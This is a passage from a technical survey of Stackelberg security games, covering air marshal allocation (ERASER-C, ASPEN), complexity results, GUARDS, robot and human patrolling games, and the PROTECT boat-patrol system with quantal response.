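The strong Stackelberg equilibrium of this game is to leave the marshal at home. All three flights are then equally attractive to the attacker, the tie-breaking rule has him choose flight 2, and the defender's loss is 1. No sensible agency would do this, since he could just as well choose flight 1, for a loss of 10. In the four-target game, shifting 0.03 of coverage was enough to turn the tie into a strict preference. No shift can make the attacker strictly prefer flight 2 here, because it always has at least as much coverage as each of the other flights. The usual defence of the tie-breaking rule therefore depends on the defender being able to adjust each target's coverage separately.

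ERASER-C, the constrained version of ERASER, includes the tours. It adds an unknown for the probability that each office sends a marshal on each tour. Each office's probabilities can add up to no more than its number of marshals. The coverage of a flight is the sum of the probabilities of the tours that contain it, and the rest of the program is as before. ERASER-C therefore never produces 1/2, 0 and 1/2 in the example. On a week of public flight data with invented payoffs and about 85,000 possible assignments, it took 1.57 seconds, while DOBSS ran out of memory.

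ERASER-C can still overestimate the coverage that marshals can provide. In *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*, Jain, Kardeş and colleagues give an example with five flights, three marshals and the tours {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5} and {5, 1}. No flight may carry two marshals. ERASER-C can assign each tour a probability of 1/2, which uses two and a half marshals on average. Each flight is on two tours, so ERASER-C calculates its coverage as 1. But two tours that do not overlap cover four flights, and both tours that include the fifth flight overlap with one of them. At most two marshals can therefore fly on any day, leaving at least one flight without a marshal. The best possible coverage is 4/5 for every flight. The defender gains 1 if the attacked flight has a marshal and loses 5 if it doesn't, so ERASER-C reports a payoff of 1 when the best achievable is −0.2.

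This error occurs because ERASER-C checks only averages for tours and offices, not any single day's complete assignment. If a line joins every two flights that share a tour, the five flights form a ring, and a ring with an odd number of flights cannot be split into separate pairs. Tours with one outbound and one return flight avoid the problem because any ring then alternates between the two types and so has an even number of flights.

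Rings with an even number of targets can also fail if the guards are not interchangeable. In the altered four-target example from the basic game, where the two guards have different pairs to choose from, ERASER-C's conditions allow coverage of 1 on all four targets, though the guards always leave one uncovered. This problem does not arise between marshals from offices in different cities, because round trips from different cities share no flights.

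### How ASPEN adds assignments one at a time

Domestic marshals often fly several legs before they return home, and ERASER-C does not give correct answers for such tours. It also returns only coverage probabilities, so someone still has to find a lottery that produces them. ASPEN, the solver that Jain, Kardeş and colleagues introduced in 2010, goes back to complete assignments of all the marshals. Any mixture of these is implementable by definition. ASPEN avoids writing them all down by *strategy generation*, which starts with a few assignments and adds a new one only when it improves the answer:

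1. Choose the flight that the attacker is to attack. With this fixed, the problem has no switches left and becomes an ordinary linear program.
2. Take a few assignments and find the best mixture of them that keeps the chosen flight the attacker's best option.
3. Read off a price for each flight from the solution. The price measures how much a little more coverage there would improve the defender's result. It can be negative, for instance where more coverage would drive the attacker away from the chosen flight.
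4. Find the one assignment of all the marshals with the highest total price.
5. If that assignment would improve the mixture, add it to the list and return to step 2. If not, stop, because no other assignment can improve it either.

The fourth step must search all the assignments without listing them, so ASPEN treats it as a network flow problem. Each marshal is a unit of flow that leaves an office, passes through the flights of one tour and ends at a common exit. Marshals who stay at home take a spare route, and no flight may receive more than one marshal. The minimum-cost flow through this network is the best new assignment.

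The five-flight ring is small enough to work through by hand. Its flights all have the same payoffs and the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, so the first step is unnecessary. The defender wants to maximize coverage of the least protected flight, and the prices go to whichever flights are least protected at the moment.

| Round | Tours in the new assignment | Flight it leaves open | Lowest coverage in the best mixture so far |
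|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | {1, 2}, {4, 5} | 3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | {2, 3}, {4, 5} | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | {3, 4}, {5, 1} | 2 | 3/4 |
| 5 | {2, 3}, {5, 1} | 4 | 4/5 |

After the fifth round, all flights have the same weight. Each assignment covers at most four of the five flights, so no new assignment can improve on the 4/5 coverage already reached, and the procedure stops. ASPEN has to generate all five two-tour assignments for a ring this small, but in large games it generates only a tiny share of the possible assignments.

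In principle, ASPEN has to repeat the procedure for every flight the attacker might choose. It avoids most of this work by using a relaxed version of ORIGAMI, which ignores most of the limits on tours, to get an optimistic estimate of the defender's payoff for each flight. ASPEN then works through the flights from the highest estimate down and stops when its best result so far is at least as good as the next estimate.

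Jain, Kardeş and colleagues tested this on random games with 200 flights and 600 round trips. With 10 marshals, ASPEN needed 126 assignments on average. A standard version of the same method, without the ORIGAMI estimates, had generated 1,532 and still not finished when the researchers stopped it at 30 minutes. ASPEN was also up to six times as fast as ERASER-C on the round trips for which ERASER-C was designed, counting the time ERASER-C needed to turn its probabilities into a lottery. With 1,000 tours of five flights each and 10 marshals, there can be up to 2.6 × 10²³ assignments, of which ASPEN generated 941 on average.

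Tambe says about 1,000 assignments are enough for his example with 10⁴¹ combinations. This is possible because, as Xu (2016) notes in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, a suitable mixture needs at most one more assignment than there are targets. For 1,000 flights that is at most 1,001 assignments, though finding the right ones is hard.

Descriptions of IRIS differ on which solver it used. Ordóñez and colleagues and the paper that introduced ASPEN name ERASER-C. Jain, An and Tambe say in *Security Games Applied to Real-World* that IRIS uses ASPEN. The service may have switched solvers. For simple round trips from separate cities, both should give the same coverage.

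### Which allocation problems are hard

ASPEN is fast on the games its designers tried, but it is not guaranteed to be fast on every game. In *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (2010), Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr worked out which kinds of security game are easy to solve and which are hard. In the table, "easy" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

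| Targets per schedule | Guards interchangeable | Guards of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| One | Easy | Easy |
| Two | Easy | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Asking whether the guards can cover every target at once helps to explain the table. When all targets have the same payoffs and the two sides' interests are opposed, solving the game answers this question, because the defender gets the full guarded payoff only if the guards can cover every target. If each guard covers one target, the problem is to match guards to targets, for which fast methods exist. If the guards are interchangeable and each covers two targets, it is also a matching problem, but one that pairs targets with each other. If each guard flies a tour of three flights, the problem is to divide the flights into groups of three taken from a fixed list, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

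Allocating marshals is NP-hard when they differ in which tours they can fly, even if each tour covers at most two flights, because an NP-hard logic puzzle can be turned into an allocation problem. The puzzle has many yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions such as "A is yes, or B is no, or C is yes". Each possible answer, such as "A is yes", appears in at most two conditions. Let each unknown be a marshal and each condition a flight. Each marshal has two possible tours, one for yes and one for no, and each tour contains the flights whose conditions that answer satisfies. The marshals can cover every flight if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

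Xu generalises this to many kinds of security games. He considers an apparently simpler problem: put a weight of zero or more on every target and find the single assignment that covers the greatest total weight. He proves that a fast method for either problem gives a fast method for the other. ASPEN roughly relies on one direction, using the assignment problem to solve the game, with dual values as the weights. The other direction is more surprising, because it means the game cannot be solved quickly unless the assignment problem can. The fundamental difficulty therefore comes entirely from the rules about who can guard what, not from the attacker's payoffs or his observation of the defender.

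For checkpoints at Los Angeles, the assignment problem only means picking the roads with the largest weights. For air marshals it is a *maximum coverage problem*, which means choosing a limited number of overlapping sets to cover as much weight as possible, and this is NP-hard in general. Patrol boats on routes through time lead to a network flow problem that computers solve quickly, so a model in which guards move can be easier to solve than one in which they do not. Xu's result covers basic games with one type of attacker. ARMOR's game has several types, which add a separate difficulty.

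The number of guards also affects computation time. Jain, An and Tambe tested eight algorithms on games modelled on the airport, the air marshals and the Coast Guard. Computation was slowest when the agency had about half the number of guards beyond which more would add nothing, and faster when it had very few guards or nearly that number.

When the best allocation is hard to compute, a simple rule may do nearly as well. *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone, 2024) studies a different game, in which an agency sends inspectors to several locations and fines people who break the rules there. Each person decides whether the gain is worth the risk of a fine. Finding the best allocation is also NP-hard in this game, even though an inspector can go anywhere. A greedy rule, which repeatedly puts inspectors where they add the most, achieves at least half of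 the best possible result. With one extra inspector, it does at least as well as the best allocation without that inspector.

In a case study of parking enforcement at Stanford University, the researchers estimated that their algorithms would raise permit income by more than $300,000 a year, or about 2%. The greedy rule's performance guarantee does not extend to air marshals, however. Jalota and colleagues show that if restrictions on where inspectors can go may take any form, the natural version of the rule can do arbitrarily badly. With some extra inspectors, it keeps a guarantee if the restrictions form a hierarchy, such as a limit for each district within a limit for the whole city, but air marshals' overlapping tours generally do not.

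### GUARDS and the many duties of airport officers

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) protects more than 400 US airports with about 48,000 officers. It screens passengers all the time, but it has too few people to run its hundreds of other security activities all at once. The Tambe group developed GUARDS (Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security) to choose among these activities. Pita and colleagues write that an early version was being tested at the Pittsburgh and Los Angeles airports in 2009. A few years later, Jain, An and Tambe described an evaluation at an unnamed airport and said that the TSA would adopt the system nationwide if it succeeded.

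A marshal is either on a flight or not, but the protection an airport officer provides also depends on what the officer is doing. Suppose an officer works in a certain concourse every other day and can either search bags or check identity papers. In an ordinary security game, the concourse's coverage would be 1/2 whichever the officer does. But if the officer always checks papers, the concourse has no protection against an attacker with convincing false ones. If the officer divides the time evenly between the two activities, that attacker faces a bag search on one day in four. To try to get past both checks, the attacker has to prepare for a bag search as well as carry false papers.

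GUARDS therefore drops the rule that payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target has a guard. The defender assigns officers to particular activities at particular targets. The attacker chooses a target and which activities to evade, and each evasion reduces his payoff. An attack fails if it meets an activity he has not prepared for. The model describes a threat by the activities it can get past, so the analyst does not have to list every weapon and route.

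The number of combinations then grows quickly. With ten activities at one target and up to three officers, there are 176 possible sets. GUARDS shrinks the problem by grouping activities that are equally effective and equally hard to evade. It chooses among the activities in a group with equal probability, because an attacker could exploit any preference. If all ten activities belong to one group, the solver only has to decide how many to run, which leaves four options, from none to three. This makes the game small enough for general-purpose solvers like the one in ARMOR.

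GUARDS is a static model, like ARMOR and IRIS. An officer carries out one activity in one place for the whole round, and the model does not include the walk to the next activity. Because GUARDS models activities in more detail, the agency has to estimate how hard each one is to evade as well as what each target is worth.

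## Patrolling games, 2008 to 2026: a guard who moves and can be watched

ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS do not model the walk from one post to the next. Researchers who program patrol robots have to model it, because a robot must travel between doors, often in plain view. Starting in 2008, they developed patrolling games, in which a guard tries to interrupt an attack by someone who can usually see where the guard is but cannot predict the guard's next random choice.

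### From a ring of robots to any floor plan

Agmon, Kraus and Kaminka began in 2008 with a model of a team of robots guarding the boundary of a site. *A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary Environments with Adversaries* (Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni, 2009) describes that model. The boundary is a ring of cells, and an intruder needs the same number of turns to get through any of them. The robots stay evenly spaced and move together. Each turn, they continue in the direction they are facing with probability p. Otherwise, they spend the turn reversing direction in the same cell.

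The patrol rule is therefore a single number, p. If p is 1, the robots never turn back, and an intruder who slips in behind one of them has until the next robot arrives. If p is very low, the robots keep turning on the spot and rarely reach the cells between them. The best p maximizes the chance that a robot visits the least protected cell in time.

This approach works only on a ring of identical cells. Basilico and colleagues extended it to any map of places and links, with targets that differ in value and in how long a break-in takes. Their running example is a floor plan of 29 cells, five of them targets, where break-ins take eight or nine turns. The guard gets the same payoff for catching an intruder as for no intrusion. If captures earned a bonus, the guard might prefer to risk a break-in for the chance of a capture.

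Their method first looks for a fixed route that makes every break-in a bad idea, for example because the guard returns to each target before a break-in there could finish. A guard on such a route can safely be predictable. If no such route exists, it looks for the probabilities with which the guard should move from each place to its neighbours.

Basilico and colleagues also explain why a moving guard cannot simply use the method behind ARMOR. In Paruchuri and colleagues' game of houses and a robber, the guard picks a whole route at random and then follows it. A robber who can watch does better by waiting to see how the route begins, because the beginning reveals part of the rest. The guard therefore has to make a new random choice at every stop.

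### Five rooms and one guard

Suppose one guard protects five equally valuable rooms and at each step can stay put or move to any other room. An attack lasts the guard's next two steps and fails if the guard is in the attacked room on either of them. The table shows the share of attacks the guard stops, first against an attacker who sees nothing and then against one who sees the guard's current room before attacking.

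| How the guard moves | Unseen | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one room at random and stays there | 0.20 | 0 |
| Walks a fixed loop from a random starting room | 0.40 | 0 |
| Moves at random to one of the other four rooms | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Picks any of the five at random, including the current one | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Alternates between two pairs of rooms, with random visits to the fifth | 0.39 | 0.39 |

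The loop stops 2/5 of unseen attacks because it passes through two different rooms in any two steps. Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2011), in *Patrolling games*, prove that no patrol can do better. An attacker can choose a room at random, and the guard can visit at most m of the n rooms during the m steps an attack takes, so the guard stops at most m/n of the attacks. They also prove that an unseen guard can stop m/n of the attacks on any map with a loop that passes through every room exactly once.

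The loop gives no protection against an attacker who can watch, because he can start as the guard leaves a room and have four steps for a two-step attack. Drawing a new random order for every round of five rooms does not help. The guard will not return to the first room of a round until the next round, so an attack on that room always succeeds if it begins as the guard leaves.

A guard who always moves at random to one of the other four rooms still has a weakness, because the guard is certain to leave the current room. An attack there fails only if the guard comes straight back, which happens one time in four. If the guard instead chooses at random among all five rooms, including the current one, each room has a 1/5 chance of a visit at each step, whatever the attacker has seen. An attack then succeeds with probability (4/5)² = 0.64, so the guard stops it with probability 0.36. This is 0.04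 less than the loop achieves against an attacker who can't watch the guard, but watching no longer helps the attacker.

*Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Brázdil, Hliněný and colleagues, 2015) gives a method that recovers most of the loss. It sets one room aside and splits the other four into two pairs. The guard visits a room from the first pair on odd steps and one from the second pair on even steps, but on any step may go to the fifth room instead. If v is the probability that the guard visits a paired room on a given step, each paired room has protection v/2, because it is due for a visit on exactly one of any two consecutive steps. The fifth room has protection 1 − v², because it goes unvisited for two steps with probability v². The two are equal when v is about 0.78, which gives all five rooms protection of 0.39.

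Brázdil and colleagues report a proof by Lamser that their method gives the best possible result for two-step attacks and an odd number of targets. Being watched therefore lowers the share of attacks the guard stops by only about 0.01 here. With six rooms, it would make no difference. The guard could choose among three rooms on odd steps and the other three on even steps, and would stop 1/3 of attacks, which is also the most an unseen guard could stop. Being watched also makes no difference in any other case where the length of the attack divides the number of rooms.

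These small losses depend on what the attacker can see. In *Regstar*, Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2021) assume that he also sees which way the guard sets off, which is reasonable if the walk takes several minutes. He then never attacks the room the guard is heading for, so only the second step is still random. Choosing uniformly among the five rooms stops only 1/5 of attacks, and the alternating rule stops none, because the attacker can pick a room the guard won't visit on the second step.

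### Corridors and uniforms

Few buildings let a guard reach every room in one step. If five rooms form a ring and attacks last four steps, an unseen guard who walks round the ring stops 4/5 of the attacks. If the rooms lie along a corridor instead, the attacker can choose one of the two end rooms at random. The guard cannot reach both ends within four steps and so stops at most half of the attacks. Walking back and forth achieves that half. Alpern and colleagues suggest including a circular route in any building that needs patrols. In their model, adding more passages does not help the guard.

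Corridors are also surprisingly hard to analyse. In a corridor of six rooms, with a shift of five steps and attacks that last three, the unseen guard stops 3/8 of the attacks if both sides play as well as they can. To hold the guard to 3/8, the attacker has to vary his target with the time, and can attack the two middle rooms only in the middle of the shift. If the attacker ignored the time, the guard could stop 13/30. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (2020) reports that Alpern and colleagues found exact answers only in very limited cases, and that the full solution for corridors, published in 2016, is very complicated. In the 2020 game, the attacker can strike anywhere along a network, such as a pipeline, not only at fixed places.

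Alpern and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the guard, as do the designers of the boat and train patrols that came into use from 2011. In *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, Alpern and Katsikas (2019) recall an earlier case in which the attacker could see the guard. In the 1970s, New York City put a uniformed policeman on every subway train. At least in the first months, he walked from the first of the ten cars to the last and back. A mugger in an end car who started as soon as the policeman left had 17 periods with no policeman in the car, where a period is the time it takes to walk from one car to the next.

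In their own model, the attacker can wait at his chosen place, where he sees whether the guard is present but not where the guard goes next. The guard uses a *Markov patrol policy*, which sets the probability of each next move based only on the guard's current position. In a lobby with two wings, where an attack takes two periods, an unseen guard could stop half the attacks.

An attacker who can watch from inside a wing does best to wait one period after the guard leaves before striking. When the guard first leaves, he is certain to be in the lobby, one step away, but a period later he may be in the other wing. The guard's best reply is to return to the lobby from a wing at once, and to leave the lobby for each wing with a probability of about 0.29. This stops only about 17% of attacks. The loss is much greater than in the five-room example because the guard has to pass through the lobby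 and, under a Markov policy, cannot remember which wing he visited last.

A visible patrol can sometimes do as well as an invisible one. In *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019), several patrollers circle a boundary while an attacker watches them for as long as he likes. By randomising the time between one patroller and the next, the defender can achieve the same chance of detection as with invisible patrollers. In a second paper titled *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (2019), the guard can reach any place from a base in one period, and the effect of a uniform depends greatly on whether the patrol's paths are fixed or unpredictable.

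### Computing a patrol for an attacker who watches

On a general map there is no formula for the best patrol, so researchers have to compute it. In static allocation, the protection of a target is a single number, its coverage probability. For a moving guard, the protection also depends on where the guard is when the attack begins. Bošanský and colleagues calculate it step by step. Let α(i, j) be the probability that a guard at place i moves to place j next. The probability of first reaching target q from place i in exactly h steps is

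r₁(i, q) = α(i, q), and

rₕ(i, q) = Σₓ α(i, x) · rₕ₋₁(x, q) for longer trips,

where the sum runs over every place x except q, so that a guard who has already arrived does not count twice. If an attack lasts d steps, the guard stops it with probability r₁ + r₂ + … + r_d. In the five-room example with uniform choices, r₁ is 1/5 and r₂ is 4 · 1/5 · 1/5 = 4/25. They add up to 9/25, or 0.36 as before.

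The attacker can choose both a target and the guard's position at which he will strike. Each program fixes one such pair, say "attack target q when the guard is at s", and finds the best policy α for the defender under which no other pair is better for the attacker. The defender solves one program for every pair and keeps the best result. Five rooms give 25 programs, and 20 places with two targets give 40. ASPEN similarly fixes the flight the attacker will attack, but it only has to consider each flight, not each combination of target and guard position.

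Each of these programs is much harder to solve than ASPEN's. The formula for rₕ multiplies α by rₕ₋₁, and both are unknown, so the program is bilinear. It is also non-convex, which means that a mixture of two good solutions can be a bad one. A triangle of three rooms shows this. Suppose attacks last three steps, and at each step the guard moves clockwise with probability p and anticlockwise otherwise. Always going clockwise (p = 1) or always going anticlockwise (p = 0) stops every attack. For any p in between, the attacker does best to strike the room the guard is just leaving, and the guard stops 1 − p(1 − p) of the attacks. At p = 1/2, the guard stops only 3/4 of them.

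In static allocation, averaging two mixed strategies averages the coverage of every target, so the result cannot be worse than both of them. A solver can therefore improve a poor allocation step by step until it reaches the best one. With patrols, the average of two policies can be worse than either, so a solver can stop at a policy that is better than all similar ones but much worse than a very different one.

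Bošanský and colleagues saw this in their tests. The solver often finished quickly with a poor result when it started from random policies, but did much better when it started from a simpler patrol that ignored the time of day. A poor result is still safe to use because the program calculates the protection it guarantees against the best attack, but the defender doesn't know how much better another patrol might be.

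When the targets move, a policy that changes with time can stop more attacks, but it takes far longer to compute. On a grid of 16 cells with two moving targets and attacks that last nine steps, the best policy that didn't change with time stopped 33% of attacks and took 31 seconds to compute. A time-dependent policy stopped 89% and took nearly four hours. On 20 cells, computing a time-dependent policy took almost 15 hours.

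Vorobeychik and colleagues have a version of their model for attacks of any length, but they solved much larger maps with the basic version, in which an attack lasts one step. When attacks are that short, a patient attacker usually beats any patrol on a map with few links. He waits until the guard is two moves away from the most valuable target, and then he cannot fail. They therefore assume that he is impatient and that every step of waiting reduces his payoff by 5%. Let v(i) be the value of the game to the attacker when he sees the guard at place i. It has to satisfy two conditions:

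- v(i) is at least his expected payoff from attacking any target now;
- v(i) is at least 0.95 · Σⱼ α(i, j) · v(j), which is what he can expect if he waits one step.

The defender chooses α to make these values as low as possible. Only the second condition, which occurs once for each place, multiplies unknowns together. General-purpose software solved games with 1,000 targets in under 200 seconds, although it guarantees only a local optimum. A version that also specified the attacker's target took nearly 300 seconds with nine targets. Vorobeychik and colleagues also tried rounding every probability to a tenth, which removes the risk of a local optimum and lost little in their tests, but this version could handle only about 50 targets.

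The danger of local optima was clearest when the defender could also pay to build new paths between 20 targets. In the rounded version's solution, the defender spent 0.45 on paths. In the solutions from two general solvers, the defender spent 3.14 and 7.35 for only slightly better protection.

### Why a guard needs a memory

Most of these programs find the best Markov policy, but a Markov policy can be much worse than a patrol that also depends on the guard's past moves. Vorobeychik and colleagues give an example with three targets in a row, where the guard can move only between neighbours and an attack takes four steps. A guard who walks back and forth between the two ends visits every target at least once every four steps and so catches every attacker.

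No Markov policy can do this. From the middle target, the guard has to go to the end that was not visited last, but a Markov policy cannot depend on which end that was. If the policy always sends the guard the same way, the other end is unprotected. If it chooses by a fair coin toss, the guard gets two chances to reach any given end during an attack and misses both a quarter of the time. The best Markov policy therefore stops 3/4 of the attacks. Adding one bit of memory to record the last end visited lets the guard stop all of them.

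This memory can be of a schedule rather than of places. Brázdil and colleagues describe five targets, all one step apart. Two of them take two steps to attack, and the other three take three steps. Two fixed rotations, one through the quick targets and one through the slow ones, advance at every step. The guard tosses a fair coin at each step. On heads the guard goes to the quick target that is due, and on tails to the slow one. Each target is due exactly once during any attack on it, so the guard stops half of all attacks.

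Their general upper limit shows that no patrol can do better. A guard who stops a share V of attacks must visit each target with probability at least V during any period as long as an attack there. A target with a k-step attack therefore needs at least V/k visits per step on average, and the guard makes only one visit per step. In the example, V · (2/2 + 3/3) is at most 1, so V is at most 1/2.

The rule needs a clock that counts to six, because the alternation and the rotation together repeat every six steps. Brázdil and colleagues prove that no rule based on a fixed number of past positions is as good, however large that number is. Earlier papers had claimed that a large enough number would always be sufficient.

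### How hard the problem is, and what solvers can handle

Even deciding whether perfect protection is possible can be extremely hard. Suppose a map has n places and every attack takes n steps. To catch every attacker, the guard must visit all n places in every n steps, which requires a loop that passes through each place exactly once. Deciding whether a map has such a loop is a standard NP-hard problem. Without one, the attacker can succeed with a probability of at least 1/n. Brázdil and colleagues conclude that even roughly estimating the best protection, with an error smaller than 1/n, is NP-hard.

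The general question came up in planning routes for drones. For one drone, as Alpern and Katsikas describe it, Ho and Ouaknine (2015) asked whether a patroller can keep returning to every place within that place's own time limit. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is even harder than allocating air marshals. The problem has no payoffs, probabilities or decisions by an attacker, so the difficulty comes entirely from scheduling the visits. Air marshals' tours also make allocation hard, but a marshal assigned to a tour covers all its flights and does not have to return to each one before a deadline.

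The problem is hard in general, but some special maps allow fast methods. If all places are one step apart, the method of Brázdil and colleagues can work with the number of targets instead of listing them. It splits the targets into groups in the same way as Euclid's method for finding a common divisor. In one test with about 7 × 10¹⁷ targets, all with the same attack time, the method produced 30 equations, which a computer solved in a fraction of a second. No real building is like that, but a guard who switches between many camera views is in a similar position, since any view is one click from any other.

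For ordinary maps, Klaška and colleagues developed Regstar, a program that gives the guard a limited memory by attaching a few labels to each place. The guard's next move can depend on the current place and label. In the example with three targets in a row, the middle target needs two labels, one for each end the guard may have come from. Regstar determines automatically what the labels stand for. Klaška and colleagues prove that with enough labels, such a patrol can come as close as one likes to the best possible patrol.

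Regstar starts with random probabilities and calculates how a small change in each one would affect the protection of the weakest target. It then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats until protection stops improving. Because the problem is non-convex, it does this from many random starting points and keeps the best result. To save time, it groups routes with the same end points and total travel time. It can therefore handle trips of different lengths, whereas earlier programs had to split every long trip into single steps and add an extra place for each.

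Klaška and colleagues tested Regstar on 18 cash machines in Montreal. Dividing the trips between them into shorter steps would have added more than 3,000 places, and the best earlier program could handle about 100. With one label per place, the best patrol scored 64, on a scale where complete protection would be close to 200. With four labels, the score rose to 81, but each run took about 20 minutes instead of five seconds.

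Memory mattered more in an office building, where the guard had to walk along corridors. In a test with ten offices on one floor, an attack took exactly as long as the guard needed to visit every office and start again. The guard could therefore protect the offices perfectly, but only by visiting them in a suitable order without wasting any time.

| Labels per place | Best protection found (out of 100) | Runs that found perfect protection |
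|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 0% |
| 2 | 50 | 0% |
| 3 | 55 | 0% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.2% |
| 6 | 100 | 12.2% |

Even with six labels, nearly nine runs in ten stopped at a worse patrol. In an easier case someone can check by hand that 100 is the maximum score, but on most maps nobody knows how close the best result found is to the best possible. The largest building tested had three floors and 30 offices, and its best score rose from 29 with one label to 56 with eight. Klaška and colleagues argue that 20 to 30 targets are enough in practice, because a single guard cannot protect a larger number well.

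The recent *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* models attacks that continue until the guard finds them, such as a hidden listening device. It drops the assumption that the attacker sees the guard, so the attacker may know the patrol policy but not where the guard is. It also adds search time. The guard may walk past an attack at first and has to choose how long to search each place. The guard aims to minimise the average time to find an attack at the worst-protected place.

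If travel took no time, the guard could use a rule as simple as a static allocation, dividing search effort among the places in fixed proportions, with more for places where attacks are harder to find. If there are three places and finding an attack at any of them takes an average of one hour of searching there, the guard would find an attack after three hours on average without travel time. If the places are an hour's travel apart, the average rises to 5.33 hours with the best regular round.

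The best order of visits depends on the map. If the places lie along a line, searching both on the way out and on the way back is always better than searching only on the way out. On a ring of four places where two close pairs lie far apart, the best simple round took 21.4 time units to find an attack, while a patrol that went round each pair twice before crossing to the other took 16.5. These examples have only three or four places, and the 2026 paper describes the general problem as unsolved.

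## Boats, ferries and trains, 2011 to 2014: patrol routes in deployed systems

Programs that compute routes for a guard the attacker can see become slow or unreliable beyond a few dozen places. But the US Coast Guard began using computed patrol routes for a whole port in 2011, and officers on the Los Angeles Metro later tested them on trains. Tambe's group built both systems and avoided the hardest part of the problem by assuming that the attacker knows how often patrols visit each place but does not react to a patrol's current position. Fang and colleagues defend this assumption for ferries by arguing that attackers also have limited resources, and that a plan that changes with what the attacker sees on the day is difficult and risky to carry out.

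### Boat patrols in Boston harbour

The Coast Guard's system, PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism), schedules the boats that guard a port's critical infrastructure. The Coast Guard has used it in Boston since April 2011. It has too few boats to keep one at any target all day.

In the group's first design, a boat could go from any target to almost any other. *PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) gives three reasons for dropping this design: it needed travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, it ignored the fact that a crew can watch several targets at once, and it seemed to micromanage the crews. The group then merged neighbouring targets into patrol areas, and the Boston tests had nine of these.

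A patrol in PROTECT is a round trip from the boat's base through neighbouring areas within a time limit. The crew does an activity in each area, even if that is only passing through. Some activities take longer and protect better, so a crew can visit many areas briefly or a few thoroughly. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) gives a sample schedule in which the first boat leaves area 1 at 3 p.m., goes through areas 5, 6 and 8 to area 9, and returns the same way.

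A firm of risk analysts estimated the value of each target from the deaths, injuries and economic damage an attack could cause. The chance that an activity stops an attack depends on how long the activity takes. Suppose the defender gets 150 if an attack on a target fails and −50 if it succeeds, and the boat's activity there stops half of all attacks. The defender's payoff for that patrol and target is then 0.5 · 150 + 0.5 · (−50) = 50. Coverage in PROTECT therefore measures the chance that an attack would fail, not only the chance that a boat is there.

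### Leaving out patrols that cannot help

The number of possible patrols grows very quickly with the time limit, but many of them are interchangeable. Shieh and colleagues illustrate this with a small port. Area 1 is the base and contains targets 1 and 2, area 2 contains target 3, and area 3 contains target 4. The crew can do a quick or a thorough activity. The table shows the defender's payoff if the attacker strikes each target.

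| Patrol | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quick, 2 quick, 1 quick | 50 | 30 | 15 | −20 |
| 1 thorough, 2 quick, 1 quick | 100 | 60 | 15 | −20 |
| 1 quick, 2 quick, 1 thorough | 100 | 60 | 15 | −20 |
| 1 thorough, 2 quick, 1 thorough | 100 | 60 | 15 | −20 |
| 1 quick, 3 quick, 2 quick, 1 quick | 50 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 quick, 2 quick, 3 quick, 1 quick | 50 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

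Only the best activity at each area counts, and the order of visits does not matter. The three patrols with a thorough activity at area 1 therefore merge into one, and so do the last two. The first patrol is *dominated*, meaning that it is never better than the thorough ones and is sometimes worse, so the solver can drop it. This leaves two of the original six choices.

PROTECT avoids writing out the full list by starting with the largest number of areas a boat could visit, which is the time limit divided by the length of the shortest activity. With 100 minutes and 10-minute activities, that is ten areas. For each set of areas and activities, it checks that the shortest round trip fits the time limit. It then tries smaller sets with better activities and stops when every area in the set has the best activity, because smaller sets would then be dominated. With a limit of 90 minutes, this method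 reduced memory use from 540 to 20 megabytes and computing time from 30 to 11 seconds. Without it, the researchers could not go beyond 90 minutes.

An and colleagues justify counting only the best activity in each area on the grounds that patrols are short and might last an hour. If a boat passes an area ten minutes after a thorough check there, the second visit adds very little. But the simplification also removes time from the game, so the solver treats a patrol that reaches a pier after ten minutes the same as one that reaches it after fifty. The boat's route only determines which sets of areas it can cover, much as an air marshal's tour determines a set of flights. So although PROTECT plans movement, its game is close to static allocation.

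Once the solver has chosen the probabilities, PROTECT picks one of the routes that fit the chosen set, each equally likely, and a random starting hour. This makes the boats harder to predict, but it does not protect a pier from someone who sees the boat leave. Shieh et al. and An et al. both leave attackers who watch in real time to future work.

### An attacker who makes mistakes

ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS assume that the attacker always picks the best target for him. PROTECT instead uses *quantal response*, a model in which he is more likely to choose better targets but is not certain to. If Gᵢ is his expected payoff from target i, given its coverage, he attacks it with probability

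qᵢ = e^(λ · Gᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λ · Gⱼ).

The number λ (lambda) measures how accurately the attacker chooses a target. If λ is 0, he is equally likely to pick any target. As λ grows, his choices come closer to those of the perfect attacker in the earlier systems.

The game with four targets and two guards from the start of the report shows why this matters. Its equilibrium coverage of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 makes every target worth 0 to the attacker, and the defender loses only 0.5 because the tie-breaking rule has the attacker choose target 1. Under quantal response, equal payoffs make the attacker equally likely to choose any target, whatever the value of λ. He attacks target 4 a quarter of the time, and the defender's average loss is about 2.08.

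Suppose that λ is 1 and the defender moves coverage from target 1 to the others, so that the four targets have coverage of 0.1, 0.4, 0.65 and 0.85. The targets are then worth 0.8, −0.4, −1.2 and −2.75 to the attacker. He chooses target 1 about 68% of the time and target 4 only 2% of the time, and the defender's average loss falls to 1.10. Against a perfect attacker, who would always choose target 1, she would lose 0.9 instead of 0.5, but this increase is smaller than the reduction in her loss against an attacker who makes mistakes.

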